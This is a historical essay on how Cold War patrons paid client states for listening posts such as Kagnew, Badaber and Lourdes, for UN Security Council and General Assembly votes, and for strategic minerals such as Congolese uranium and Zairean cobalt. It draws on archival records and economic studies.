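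By 1969 the United States had set aside $141.6 million in military aid for Ethiopia, more than half of its total for Africa. Nutter's briefing for the defense secretary, *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs*, called the weapons "essentially quid pro quo" for the use of the Kagnew listening station. Duplicating the station would cost $115 million, if a suitable site could be found, while aid to Ethiopia cost $12–13 million a year. The emperor always wanted more aid, and in 1967 he brought Washington a list of requests worth over $150 million but went home with an increase of $2.5 million. Nutter did not expect him to threaten the station, because his forces depended on American equipment and spare parts.

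In return for the base, the United States also kept quiet about how the emperor governed. Meisler (1972), in *Ethiopia*, reported that Sweden had threatened to end its aid unless the Ethiopian parliament passed a land reform, and that American officials would never do the same. Meisler thought Kagnew was the reason. An embassy official told him privately that the military aid was "rent for the base". The Ethiopian army used much of the aid against Eritrean rebels, whose attacks sometimes hit Americans too.

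In 1965 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, finished two large dish antennas at Kagnew, in Asmara, Ethiopia, for listening to Soviet spacecraft on their way to the Moon and the planets. The site was code-named Stonehouse. The Space Review's *Stonehouse* explains that Soviet probes sent their data only when they were in view of the Soviet ground station in Crimea. Asmara lies roughly south of Crimea, so the probes were above its horizon at the same time. An antenna in Maryland that the NSA borrowed in 1963 had caught only the last part of one probe's transmission. When Luna 9 sent the first photographs from the Moon's surface in 1966, the Americans at Kagnew recorded them better than the Soviets did. But James Burke, who worked on these interceptions, admitted that it was "hard to show a direct connection" between them and national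 security.

Around 6,000 Americans, including families, lived in Asmara at the peak. In 1972 Washington decided to cut 565 military posts within months. The State Department told diplomats in *Telegram 32156 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Ethiopia* (1972) to explain the cut, if asked, as a saving that conditions and technology allowed. In April 1973 the Defense Department proposed closing the whole station in June 1974, four years before the agreement ran out, mainly because of budget concerns.

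The State Department's Africa bureau objected. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for African Affairs*, Newsom warned that without the base "a substantial part of the rationalization for this support" would disappear in Congress. He had made a similar point in the Senate in 1970, when he agreed that relations with Ethiopia would be like those with most other countries if the United States could get rid of Kagnew. He now proposed to withdraw slowly and keep paying for training and spare parts for five years so that the emperor could find other suppliers. Haile Selassie was about to visit Washington to ask for more weapons because the Soviet Union was arming Somalia.

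Newsom was only partly right. Army officers overthrew the emperor in 1974, and in January 1975 the war with the Eritrean rebels reached Asmara. The deep-space team burned its papers, smashed what it could not ship home and left. *Stonehouse*, an internal NSA history, plays down the loss because the agency had already planned to close the site in 1976 and had been preparing replacements. Yet in 1975 the United States agreed to sell Ethiopia up to $7 million in replacement arms, and a White House official approved the sale of 16 fighter jets, according to the documents listed in the State Department's *Horn of Africa*. By then Somalia's Soviet weapons and the Soviet base at Berbera were probably a stronger reason to arm Ethiopia than Kagnew was.

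The US Navy still wanted the station in Ethiopia. In the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Senior Review Group*, from February 1976, a Pentagon official says that without it communications would be delayed a quarter of the time. Satellites could take over some of the work by 1979, but the military did not want to rely on them alone, partly because the Soviets might disable them. Ethiopia had already asked to discuss a closing date. The officials decided to keep the station as long as they could and to negotiate slowly if Ethiopia pressed them.

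In February 1977 President Carter cut military aid to Ethiopia because of its human rights record. By April the new ruler, Mengistu Haile Mariam, had told the Americans to close Kagnew, and the first Soviet weapons were arriving. Country Studies' *Foreign Policy of the Derg* states that satellites had by then taken away most of the station's value. That is true of its interception work, though the Navy evidently disagreed about its other work. Mengistu gave up the station a year before the lease ended, when it was already losing value, and the Soviet Union soon sent him far more weapons than the Americans ever had.

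### Peshawar and Iran

Pakistan got much more than Ethiopia did. *Not at Any Price* (Bolsinger 2021) puts American military aid from the mid-1950s to 1965 at roughly $1 billion, with another $500 million in economic support. In return, Pakistan let the United States run several intelligence sites, the largest under a secret ten-year lease at Badaber, near Peshawar. These sites collected telemetry, photographs and air samples on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. Washington gave the aid partly in the hope that Pakistani troops would help defend the Middle East.

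Hosting American spies could be dangerous. The U-2 spy plane that the Soviets shot down in May 1960 had taken off from Peshawar, Pakistan, and Nikita Khrushchev threatened the countries that allowed such flights. Pakistan accepted the danger because it wanted weapons against India. It had little interest in Soviet missiles, so it could threaten to stop helping without risking intelligence it cared about.

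The bargain broke down over India. The United States sent arms to India after its border war with China in 1962, and Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, drew closer to China. When India and Pakistan fought in 1965, Washington stopped arms deliveries to both. Each government thought the other was exploiting it. Pakistan did not renew the lease when it expired in 1968, and the Americans had left by 1970.

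Iran gained from this quarrel. In August 1965 President Johnson ordered officials to find alternatives to the Pakistani sites, and the heads of American intelligence concluded that Iran was technically the best place. According to the State Department's summary of its records, Armin Meyer, the ambassador in Tehran, objected that the United States would first have to improve relations with the Shah, who resented paying high interest on American weapons while less loyal countries got theirs free. The Shah also talked of buying from the Soviet Union. On 23 May 1966 Johnson approved $200 million in new arms sales to Iran, and a week later he approved a plan to prepare sites there in case Pakistan closed its own. The Shah bought some Soviet equipment anyway. In 1968 Johnson agreed to a six-year plan for $600 million in military credit.

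Unlike Haile Selassie, the Shah was now paying for most of what he received. *Lyndon B. Johnson and Arms Credit Sales to Iran 1964–1968* (McGlinchey, 2013) describes Iran's change from a minor recipient of military aid into a buyer on credit. The Shah won permission to buy advanced weapons, and better terms for buying them. The CIA supported him. Its director, Richard Helms, told President Nixon that the listening posts were "entirely dependent upon the continuing willingness of the Shah", and Nixon approved an arms request that the State and Defense departments both opposed.

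When the 1979 revolution closed the American listening posts in Iran, the United States needed access to another country near the Soviet test ranges. China agreed to run two stations in its far west with American equipment and to share the results.

### What gave a host leverage

Some hosts may have had more leverage than others because the intelligence from their territory was better or harder for the patron to get elsewhere. Iran's leverage grew as Soviet missile tests became more worrying and Pakistan less available, and Pakistan's shrank once Washington had alternatives. But in the same years Iran's oil income rose, Britain announced that it would leave the Gulf, and the Shah supported Johnson over Vietnam when many Third World leaders did not, so he might have got many of his weapons even without the listening posts.

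Ethiopia fits this explanation less well. In 1969 the Pentagon gave some of the work at Kagnew its highest priority and knew of no feasible alternative, so the emperor should have been able to charge a great deal, but he got only about $12 million a year. If he had closed the station, his tanks and aircraft would soon have run out of spare parts. The Shah, by contrast, had oil money and could buy arms elsewhere. A host's dependence on the patron therefore mattered as much as the patron's need for the site.

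Bolsinger argues that secrecy made these bargains both more generous and less stable. American leaders did not have to defend the payments in public, and intelligence agencies lobbied inside the government for whatever the host wanted. But few people knew the terms, which were sometimes unwritten, so either side could easily misjudge how much the other needed it, as both seem to have done in Pakistan.

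### Lourdes and captured weapons

The largest Soviet listening post abroad was at Lourdes, near Havana, where from the 1960s Soviet technicians intercepted telephone and satellite traffic from the United States. No other Soviet ally was nearly as close to the American mainland. During the Cold War, Moscow did not pay separately for the station or for Cuba's troops in Africa. After 1991 Russia had to pay for the station, mostly in oil and other goods, and by the late 1990s the rent was about $200 million a year. That was more than the United States had set aside in military aid to Ethiopia over the sixteen years to 1969, though the dollar had lost much of its value since then. In 2001 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would close the station. Cuba protested, but Russian generals said they could spend the money better on satellites.

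Clients and allies could also hand over enemy weapons. In 1958 a Taiwanese fighter fired an American Sidewinder missile that stuck in a Chinese aircraft without exploding. China was slow to give the missile to the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that he withheld missile technology until it did. Soviet engineers then copied the Sidewinder. Vietnam later sent the Soviet Union captured American aircraft, and Egypt, after it changed sides in the 1970s, supplied the United States with Soviet-made fighters for American pilots to train against. Such aircraft could be very useful, but a client could reveal their secrets only once, while the host of a listening post could keep asking for more because the post was useful only while it stayed open.

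### Why better satellites needed more ground

Kagnew and Lourdes suggest that satellites made foreign territory less valuable, but Bateman found that the United States needed more access to foreign ground to operate its satellites as they improved. Early photographic satellites dropped their film to Earth in capsules, while later ones radioed down what they had collected. A missile warning or the position of a Soviet ship is useful only if it arrives within minutes, so the United States needed antennas in the right places, often abroad.

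In 1961 the US Air Force opened a station near Pretoria, South Africa, to track missiles and satellites launched from Florida. The South African government soon began to use it as leverage, hoping among other things to buy American submarines. Chester Bowles, a senior American diplomat, complained of "direct and indirect pressure to make concessions" that would hurt the United States at the United Nations. The Pentagon reconsidered whether it needed the station and concluded that it did, because ships were too unstable for accurate tracking and other African sites had worse problems. Despite this leverage, South Africa never got the submarines, which Washington could not easily sell to a government that practised apartheid. The Pentagon agreed to close the station in 1977.

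Zanzibar, an island off East Africa, expelled a tracking station instead of bargaining over it. NASA, the American civilian space agency, had built the station in 1960, while the island was still under British protection. Nationalists saw it as a sign of American imperialism. Zanzibar became independent in December 1963, and the next month its new president ordered NASA to leave by April. American officials were alarmed that a government would expel even a civilian station, which they had expected to be safer than a military one.

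A later government review recommended sites in western Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which could offer "a comfortable degree of certainty". The United States did not follow this advice strictly. NASA built a station in Madagascar in 1964 and lost it in a revolution about ten years later, and the Air Force stayed in the Seychelles and paid more for it. Morocco lost a planned satellite-watching telescope around 1980 by asking for weapons that Washington did not want to supply. But the most important stations went to Australia and to British-controlled territory.

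The station at Nurrungar, in the South Australian desert, shows why the need for foreign sites persisted. It received data from satellites that watched for Soviet and Chinese missile launches from about 22,000 miles up. A satellite at that height keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can see about a third of the globe, so its ground station has to be within that third. Guam was a possible alternative, but Soviet ships could have come close enough to jam the signals there. Officials estimated in 1974 that moving the station would take one to two years and weaken the warning system in the meantime.

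Technology reduced the need for some stations. From 1983 NASA used satellites to relay data from other satellites, and it closed many of its foreign tracking sites. But technology also made other places more useful, and the patron could sometimes choose the type of host as well as the place. This worked against a country like Ethiopia, which had charged for its land, and favored a country like Australia, which hardly did. In the mid-1980s, when American wheat subsidies were hurting the country's exports, Australia's foreign minister, Bill Hayden, suggested using the stations as a bargaining chip, but the prime minister, Bob Hawke, refused.

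## United Nations votes

A country with no useful harbour, runway or antenna site still had a vote at the United Nations. No patron could seize that vote, because only the country's own government could cast it. A poor island's vote also counted as much as a superpower's. The amount a patron would pay for a vote depended on which UN body was voting and how close the result was likely to be.

### What a vote could decide

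Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, whether it is as small as the Maldives or as large as India. Most Assembly resolutions are not binding on governments, but the Assembly also sets the UN's budget, admits new members, elects the Security Council's non-permanent members and decides which of two rival governments represents a country. Most questions need a simple majority of the states voting yes or no, while "important questions", such as the budget, need two-thirds.

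The Security Council is smaller than the General Assembly and can impose sanctions or authorize war in decisions that bind every member. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can each veto a resolution. Ten other states serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need four of the others. A superpower can therefore block a resolution alone but needs other states' votes to pass one.

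Until 1965 the Security Council had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes. In June 1950 the resolution that asked UN members to help defend South Korea got exactly seven, including those of Cuba and Ecuador. The Soviet Union could have vetoed it but was boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government held China's seat.

### China's seat

After the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan but kept China's seat at the UN, including its veto in the Security Council. The United States worked for two decades to keep the Nationalists in that seat. Their vote was of some use to Washington, but it mainly wanted to keep a second communist veto out of the Security Council and to deny Beijing recognition as the government of China.

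At first the United States asked the General Assembly each year not to discuss China's representation. As new states joined, these votes became harder to win, and in 1960 the United States prevailed by only 42 votes to 34, with 22 abstentions. In 1961 it instead had the Assembly declare the issue an "important question", which required only a simple majority and passed by 61 votes to 34. From then on Beijing needed two-thirds of the votes, and Washington needed only a little over a third to keep it out.

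Both Chinese governments courted the new African members. Taiwan sent teams of farm experts from 1961, with American support. Beijing later lent Tanzania and Zambia the money for a railway to the coast, but both had recognized Beijing before the work began, so the railway hardly explains their votes.

African governments could also use the contest to get things that had nothing to do with China. In 1961 the Soviet Union was blocking Mauritania's admission to the UN until its client Mongolia was admitted too. The Nationalists regarded Mongolia as Chinese territory and threatened to veto its admission. Mauritania's French-speaking neighbours wanted Mauritania admitted, and Washington feared that they would otherwise turn against Taiwan in the Assembly. President Kennedy pressed the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, to give way, secretly promising to use the American veto if necessary to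 keep Beijing out, and both countries were admitted.

A motion to seat Beijing tied at 47 votes each in 1965 and got a 51 to 49 majority in 1970, far short of the two-thirds it needed. In July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit China, so governments that had been voting against Beijing to please Washington had less reason to do so. On 25 October 1971, while Kissinger was ending a visit to Beijing, the Assembly rejected the two-thirds requirement by 59 votes to 55. The requirement would have survived if three governments had changed sides. The Assembly then voted 76 to 35 to give Beijing the seat and expel the Nationalists. Four days later the US Senate voted down the foreign aid bill, partly out of anger at how aid recipients had voted.

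### What a Council seat was worth

Votes for and against China's two governments were mixed up with trade, ideology and old friendships, so it is hard to say what any one vote cost. The Security Council makes a better test because its elected members join and leave on fixed dates. They cannot serve two terms in a row, so they must leave after two years however good their relations with Washington are. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, estimated the value of a seat by comparing the aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years, allowing for worldwide changes in aid and for regional trends. They used data on American economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001.

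On average, a seat on the UN Security Council was associated with 59% more American aid and 8% more UN aid. For a typical developing country, that meant about $16 million more a year from the United States and $1 million more from the UN. The American estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from roughly zero to about 150%, and the UN increase is small enough to be due to chance.

A seat on the Council raised aid more in years when the Council had more to decide. Kuziemko and Werker counted the *New York Times* articles in each year that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council, and sorted the years into three groups by that count. In the years with the fewest articles, a seat brought no extra American aid. In the years with the most, which included those of the Korean War and the 1991 Gulf War, a seat raised American aid by nearly 170%, or about $45 million, and UN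 aid by 53%. Most of the extra UN aid came through the children's agency UNICEF, whose directors had all been American.

The 170% figure depends a good deal on how one treats years in which a country got no aid. Kuziemko and Werker measured proportional change and entered those years as $1, so going from nothing to a few million dollars counted as an enormous rise. With those years excluded, the gain in busy years fell to about 40%, and members serving in quiet years got noticeably less aid than usual, which is odd if a seat is always worth something. The gain in busy years appears in every version they tried, but its size is uncertain.

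They also tracked aid year by year around each term. The percentages below are relative to a country's own level of American aid in ordinary years.

| Year | Change in American aid |
|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% |
| Year of election | +52% |
| First year on the Council | +55% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% |
| First year after leaving | +22% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% |

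The changes before election and after leaving are too small to tell apart from zero. (So, strictly, is the change in the first year on the Council.)

This timing counts against two more innocent explanations. If a seat simply drew attention to a poor country's needs, donors would be unlikely to forget those needs as soon as the term ended. If a country won both the seat and the aid because it was becoming more prominent, its aid should have started to rise before the election and stayed high afterwards. The difference between busy and quiet years is even harder to explain in these ways, because governments start campaigning for a seat years in advance. Cameroon and Angola could not have known that the United States would want the Council's backing to invade Iraq while they were members in 2003.

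The timing does not prove that the money changed any votes, because Kuziemko and Werker could not observe how a government would have voted without the aid. Proposers usually count their supporters before they call a vote, which is why most resolutions pass unanimously and few fail. Some of the aid may have gone to governments that would have agreed anyway.

### Who got paid, and how

In a later study, *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues recorded every vote that Security Council members cast on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members got extra money only if they voted with the United States. Friendly governments got it as American aid, while less friendly ones got larger loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

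Dreher and colleagues attribute the use of two routes to what American voters would notice. The president's opponents can easily attack aid to an unfriendly government, but few voters follow how the IMF and the World Bank decide on loans. The United States has the largest share of votes in both institutions, and both are based in Washington. Pressuring them too often would damage their reputation for independence, so the United States has a reason to keep this route for countries that it would be embarrassing to pay directly.

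Tanzania was on the Security Council in 1975 and 1976, and its American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined. Bangladesh, which was moving away from Washington in its General Assembly votes, joined in 1979. Its American aid fell that year, but its IMF commitments rose from nothing to $85 million, and then to $400 million the next year. In December 1979 it voted for the resolution calling on Iran to release its American hostages. These cases are only illustrations, since poor countries have other reasons to borrow. An IMF spokesman told the Washington Post that the IMF's loans to Tanzania had more to do with the price of oil (Lynch 2006, *Security Council Seat Tied to Aid*).

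An elected member's vote in the Security Council could matter even when a resolution was sure to pass, because the United States often wants more than the nine votes it needs. Dreher and colleagues point to evidence that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for the use of force by 6 to 10 percentage points. An elected member would hardly be worth bribing if only its voting power mattered. On a measure that Kuziemko and Werker cite, each elected member has less than 0.2% of the power in the Council and each permanent member has 19.6%, because a permanent member can block any resolution and an elected member's vote is seldom decisive.

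In November 1990 the UN Security Council voted 12 to 2 to authorize force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. China abstained instead of using its veto, and according to a member of Congress the American administration then released a $140 million World Bank loan to it. Yemen voted no and lost its American aid. Thomas Pickering, then the American ambassador to the UN, recalled to Lynch that Secretary of State James Baker told the Yemenis it was "the most expensive vote they'd ever cast".

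Pickering also said that the United States usually gave aid because there was need, though a seat on the Council might be the deciding factor. Other officials denied trading aid for votes. American economic aid to three African members changed in different ways around the planned Iraq vote of 2003. Between 2001 and 2003, aid to Angola nearly doubled and aid to Cameroon more than tripled, and both fell the year after. Aid to Guinea dropped by $10 million. Dreher and colleagues count Guinea among the less friendly members, which Washington would be expected to help through the IMF or World Bank instead. The United States never put its resolution to a vote, so none of the three had to vote for it.

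All this evidence concerns American money. It does not show whether the Soviet Union paid its clients for Council votes in the same way.

### The weak hold on the General Assembly

One vote in an Assembly of about 150 rarely changed the result, and a patron could usually find a replacement. Voting with a patron could also hurt the client politically, because regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement expected their members to vote together, and its own citizens could see how it had voted.

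In November 1975 the Assembly declared by 72 votes to 35, with 32 abstentions, that Zionism was a form of racism. The United States campaigned hard against the resolution. Egypt, Jordan, Turkey, Pakistan and Brazil, which had all received American aid, voted for it. So did Portugal, which had let the United States use a runway to supply Israel with weapons two years earlier.

The Soviet Union had the same trouble after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. It vetoed a resolution in the Council. The Assembly then took up the matter and in January 1980 voted 104 to 18 to deplore the invasion and call for foreign troops to leave. The text did not name the Soviet Union, which made it easier to support. Iraq, which bought most of its weapons from Moscow, voted for it. So did Pakistan and Nigeria, which both had Soviet-backed steelworks under construction. India, Algeria and Syria abstained.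 Moscow could count on the Warsaw Pact, apart from Romania, and on a few clients that depended on it heavily, such as Cuba, Vietnam, Ethiopia and Angola.

Standing by Moscow could also hurt an ally. Cuba had competed with Colombia for a Security Council seat through more than 150 rounds of voting in the General Assembly, but it gave up within days of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Mexico took the seat.

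*Linking US Foreign Aid to UN Votes* (Rose 2018) reports that studies of aid and Assembly votes have mixed results. More recent studies separate the votes Washington cared about from the rest, and they generally find that it used aid sparingly but with some success. This fits the pattern in the Council, where money followed the votes that mattered. In 2016 the State Department called only 14 of the Assembly's 99 recorded votes important, so a patron that tried to buy support on all of them would have wasted most of its money.

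### Tying aid to votes by law

Members of Congress have often wanted a more general rule linking aid to UN votes. A 1983 law required the State Department to report every year on how each country had voted, and restricted aid to countries that consistently opposed the United States. Congress removed the restriction in 1990 but kept the report.

Donald Trump revived the idea in December 2017, when the Assembly was about to criticize his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. "Let them vote against us; we'll save a lot," he said. The resolution passed the next day by 128 votes to 9, with Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan in favour. Nikki Haley, his ambassador to the UN, drafted a policy to link aid more closely to votes. Rose warned that such a policy would leave out most of what the United States wants from other countries. Half of the 59 Assembly votes that the State Department called important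 between 2012 and 2016 concerned either Israel and the Palestinians or weapons of mass destruction.

Supporters of tying American aid to UN votes agree that the two have not been closely linked. The Heritage Foundation's *Use U.S. Aid to Increase Support in the United Nations* finds "no meaningful relationship" between them. Of 178 countries that received American assistance from 2020 to 2022, about three-quarters voted against the United States in most contested votes. Egypt is the clearest example. It scored 34% in 2024 on the State Department's measure of agreement with the United States, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The measure gives a full point for voting the same way and half a point when one side abstains or the other country is absent. The House version of the 2026 aid bill still set aside at least $1.425 billion for Egypt, PolicyRisk reports. Egypt's peace with Israel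 and its control of the Suez Canal matter far more to Washington than its votes.

The second Trump administration has pushed harder to tie aid to UN votes. Mike Waltz, then the nominee for ambassador to the UN, told senators in July 2025 that votes "absolutely should be" used to decide who gets aid, and complained that African states sided with the United States only 29 to 32% of the time, according to Middle East Eye's *Trump's pick for UN ambassador says he'll use aid as 'leverage'* (2025). A House bill introduced in February 2025 would bar most aid to any country that votes against the United States in a majority of recorded votes, though Congress.wiki lists no progress on it since. A Senate bill would set the threshold at 50% agreement, according to CongressDocket's summary. Based on the 2024 scores, that would cut off every Arab state, including Egypt and Jordan.

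Congress has so far settled for something much milder. The House Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary of the 2026 aid law, describes a requirement that the secretary of state consider each country's voting record. In the softer text that the House passed, as published by the U.S. Congress, the secretary "should review, among other factors," how a government votes. The secretary can therefore easily keep paying a country with a poor record.

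A fixed threshold is also a problem because a country's score can fall when the United States changes its own votes. In 2024 the average member agreed with the United States 46% of the time, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*, and the United States voted against 54% of the resolutions that came to a vote. News Arena India's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026) reports that it voted against 90% of those that passed in 2025. A government that voted the same way in both years would probably have looked much less friendly in 2025.

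### A rule that powerful states can stop accepting

Some governments still compete hard for Assembly votes. *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, describes Ukraine's campaign to keep other states on its side after Russia's full-scale invasion. At first 141 states voted for its resolutions, but by December 2025 only 79 did. Ukraine cares about the number because it uses the votes to show that Russia is isolated.

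The United States seems to mind isolation less. In July 2026 the Assembly adopted a declaration on urban development by 148 votes to 2, with only Israel joining the United States against it, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026). The American representative objected to several passages, including those on sanctions, climate change and gender. A client cannot get much in return for its vote from a patron that is willing to lose by 146 votes.

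Unlike a runway, a UN vote is useful to a patron only while powerful states accept the rule of one vote per country and care about the result. They accepted the rule in 1945 partly because the veto protected them on the most important decisions. They can also press to change it. In 1985, after the United States had been losing votes in the General Assembly for years, Congress decided to cut the American share of the UN's budget from 25% to 20% unless countries got votes on spending in proportion to what they paid. The Assembly kept one vote per country, but agreed the next year to seek consensus on the budget, which gave the largest contributors more influence.

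The same complaint has returned. According to Schaefer's (2026) testimony to Congress, the UN charges the United States 22% of its regular budget and the countries that pay least under $40,000 each, yet their votes in the Assembly are equal. The 2027 aid bill that the House debated in July 2026 would keep the review of voting records, according to the Congressional Record (2026). It would also give no money to the UN's regular budget, which pays for Assembly meetings.

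## Raw materials

Patrons could stockpile minerals years ahead, unlike votes, which they could use only on the day they were cast. They could also recycle minerals, find them in other countries or learn to do without them. Mineral exporters could therefore sometimes charge very high prices for a year or two, but seldom for much longer.

### What made a material strategic

American officials called a mineral "strategic and critical" when the country's factories needed it and the foreign supply was uncertain. *Cobalt*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Barbera 1982), puts the number of such minerals at several dozen, including chromium, manganese and platinum. As with runways, a producer had little leverage if the buyer could switch to another seller or another material. Steelmakers can buy iron ore from many countries. A loudspeaker factory may be able to change its magnets within a year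 or so, but a maker of jet engines has to test a new alloy at length before using it.

A patron could meet its own need for a material by securing as much as it consumed from whichever country was cheapest, but to keep the material from its rival, it had to control nearly every source available to the rival, including deposits that geologists had not yet found. The United States had little reason to try this for most minerals, because the Soviet Union had large deposits of its own. Uranium in the 1940s was an exception, since some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had very little.

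### Congolese uranium

The richest uranium ore known in 1940 came from Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Belgian Congo that belonged to the Belgian company Union Minière. That year the company's director, Edgar Sengier, shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to New York. According to the National Park Service, he wanted to keep it from Germany and perhaps sell it for more than Britain and France were offering. The ore sat in a Staten Island warehouse for over two years because the US government did not want it at first. Germany captured even more Congolese ore in Belgium, 3,500 tons according to Big Think.

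The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, bought Sengier's ore and then the output of the reopened Shinkolobwe mine. *Uranium Security in the DRC* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2024) attributes two-thirds of the project's nuclear material to Shinkolobwe. In 1944 Belgium's government in exile gave the United States and Britain first claim on the Congo's uranium, and the two allies set up a joint agency to buy ore elsewhere. In April 1945 their troops removed about 1,100 tons of the captured Belgian ore from Stassfurt, in the future Soviet zone of Germany.

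General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought that a lack of good ore might delay a Soviet bomb for twenty years. A more cautious 1945 assessment in State Department records found "no possibility" of complete control over the world's uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. It also estimated the minimum working stock for an atomic programme at only 100 tons. A country that needs so little can make do with poor ore. The Soviet Union mined some in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Central Asia, and tested its first bomb in 1949.

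Belgium was promised a share in any commercial use of atomic energy. The Congolese who dug the ore had no government of their own to bargain for them, though in 1959 the colony's university received a small American research reactor. By then the United States was paying high prices for uranium from its own western states, and Shinkolobwe's best ore was gone. The Americans stopped buying Congolese ore around the time the Congo became independent in 1960, and Union Minière sealed the mine with concrete.

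The new state therefore never got to bargain over its most famous mineral, but it still received a great deal of American attention. Its first prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, accepted Soviet aircraft to fight a secession in the mining province of Katanga, and the United States backed his opponents. One of them, the army chief Joseph Mobutu, took power for good in 1965 and later renamed the country Zaire. The United States mainly wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of a large country in central Africa, although the copper and cobalt mines added to the country's importance.

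### Synthetic rubber

Early in 1942 Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and the United States lost about nine-tenths of its natural rubber supply. The government paid for factories that made a substitute from petroleum and alcohol. American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944.

After the war American buyers could reach the plantations again, but they no longer depended on them as heavily. Aircraft and heavy trucks still needed tyres of natural rubber, which stands up to heat better than synthetic rubber. For most other uses buyers could choose whichever was cheaper, and this limited what a rubber-growing country could charge.

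By 1952 rubber prices had fallen from their Korean War peak, and Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, was short of rice. Washington would not pay more than the market price for Ceylon's rubber. China needed rubber and agreed to trade rice for it at well above the world price. The United States, which was trying to keep rubber out of China, refused Ceylon economic aid until 1956. It could have bought the rubber itself, but it evidently did not think keeping it from China was worth the extra money.

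### Zaire's cobalt

Cobalt helps alloys keep their strength at high temperatures, so jet engine makers use it. In the 1970s it was also used in magnets, cutting tools, paint and catalysts. Zaire refined 53% of the world's supply in 1979, while the United States mined none. Most cobalt is a by-product of copper or nickel mining, so companies cannot easily produce more when only the price of cobalt rises.

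In May 1978 Zairean rebels based in Angola invaded Shaba, as Katanga was now called, and took the mining town of Kolwezi. French and Belgian paratroopers soon drove them out. The mines stopped only briefly, and Zaire produced more cobalt that year than the year before. The price still rose, because several Western economies were booming at once, the United States had stopped selling cobalt from its government stockpile in 1976, and frightened manufacturers began to hoard. *Cobalt Supply Security*, from the US Geological Survey, gives an average spot price of $8 a pound before the invasion and $45 seven months later. Zaire, which set the price for regular customers, raised it from about $5.50 in 1977 to $25 by 1979.

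Besides the money, Mobutu got help staying in power. American aircraft flew in supplies for the paratroopers and later flew in a mostly Moroccan force that guarded the province. Western creditors repeatedly rescheduled his government's debts despite its notorious corruption. It is hard to say how much of this he owed to cobalt, since more than two thousand Europeans lived in Kolwezi and the rebels had come from a Marxist state where Cuban troops were stationed.

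Meanwhile, American users cut back on cobalt. Barbera estimated how much less each industry used from 1976 to 1980 than expected from its growth.

| Use | Share of American consumption | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engines and gas turbines | 25% | 10% |
| Magnets | 23% | 22% |
| Machinery and cutting tools | 17% | 24% |
| Paints | 15% | 15% |
| Catalysts | 10% | 6% |
| Ceramics | 8% | 38% |
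| All uses | 100% | 19% |

Some of this shift away from cobalt would have happened without the price rise. Paint makers, for example, were already moving to water-based paints, which need no cobalt. Magnet makers had a good alternative in ceramic magnets, which were in nearly all car radios by 1980. Engine makers had little reason to economize. A military engine that cost $3–4 million contained about 900 pounds of cobalt, which even at $100 a pound would have been at most about 3% of the price. Engine makers did recover more scrap and return to cobalt-free alloys they had developed earlier, but they did not get these into production until 1981. Across all industries, recycled metal rose from 2.4% to 6.9% of American cobalt consumption.

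New mines were less successful. In 1980 investors put money into two American cobalt deposits, Blackbird in Idaho and Madison in Missouri, which needed a price of $20–26 a pound to break even. By May 1982 the price was $12.50 and both projects had stopped. Investors also feared that Zaire, with much richer ore, would deliberately undercut them. The government found it cheaper to buy 5.2 million pounds at about $15 for the stockpile, which then held roughly two and a half years of ordinary consumption. Barbera cites an Interior Department estimate that even a severe two-year shortfall in both Zaire and neighbouring Zambia would cost the United States about $1.8 billion, in an economy of $3 trillion.

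Zaire and Zambia could not keep the price of cobalt up. It fell to $3.60 a pound in early September 1985, according to The Northern Miner's *Metals Report Cobalt shows political clout*. The two governments then tried to take control of the market, and the price almost doubled within days, but by mid-November it was below $4 again. Demand did not recover until the early 1990s, according to The Northern Miner's *Changes in the cobalt market*. Zaire's boom lasted about three years and was followed by more than ten poor ones.

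### Rhodesian chrome

Chromium makes steel hard and keeps it from rusting, and Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, had the world's second-largest deposits. More than 95% of its people were black. In November 1965 its white minority government declared independence from Britain to avoid moving towards majority rule. No state recognized the new country. The UN Security Council banned Rhodesia's main exports in December 1966 and almost all trade with it in May 1968, and the United States voted for both resolutions. Rhodesia was therefore not an American client, but American steelmakers wanted its chromium.

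With Rhodesian ore banned, the Soviet Union became the main alternative supplier. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Executive-Legislative Consultation on Foreign Policy* (1982) describes how metals executives argued in Congress that the sanctions made the United States depend on its enemy for a material used in weapons. A witness from Colt Industries suggested that Moscow was buying Rhodesian ore and reselling it, because the titanium content of Soviet shipments looked Rhodesian. A US Geological Survey test tended to refute this, but many members kept believing it for years. The State Department replied that industry inventories, other suppliers and the government stockpile could cover the need. Talk of drawing down the stockpile added to some members' alarm.

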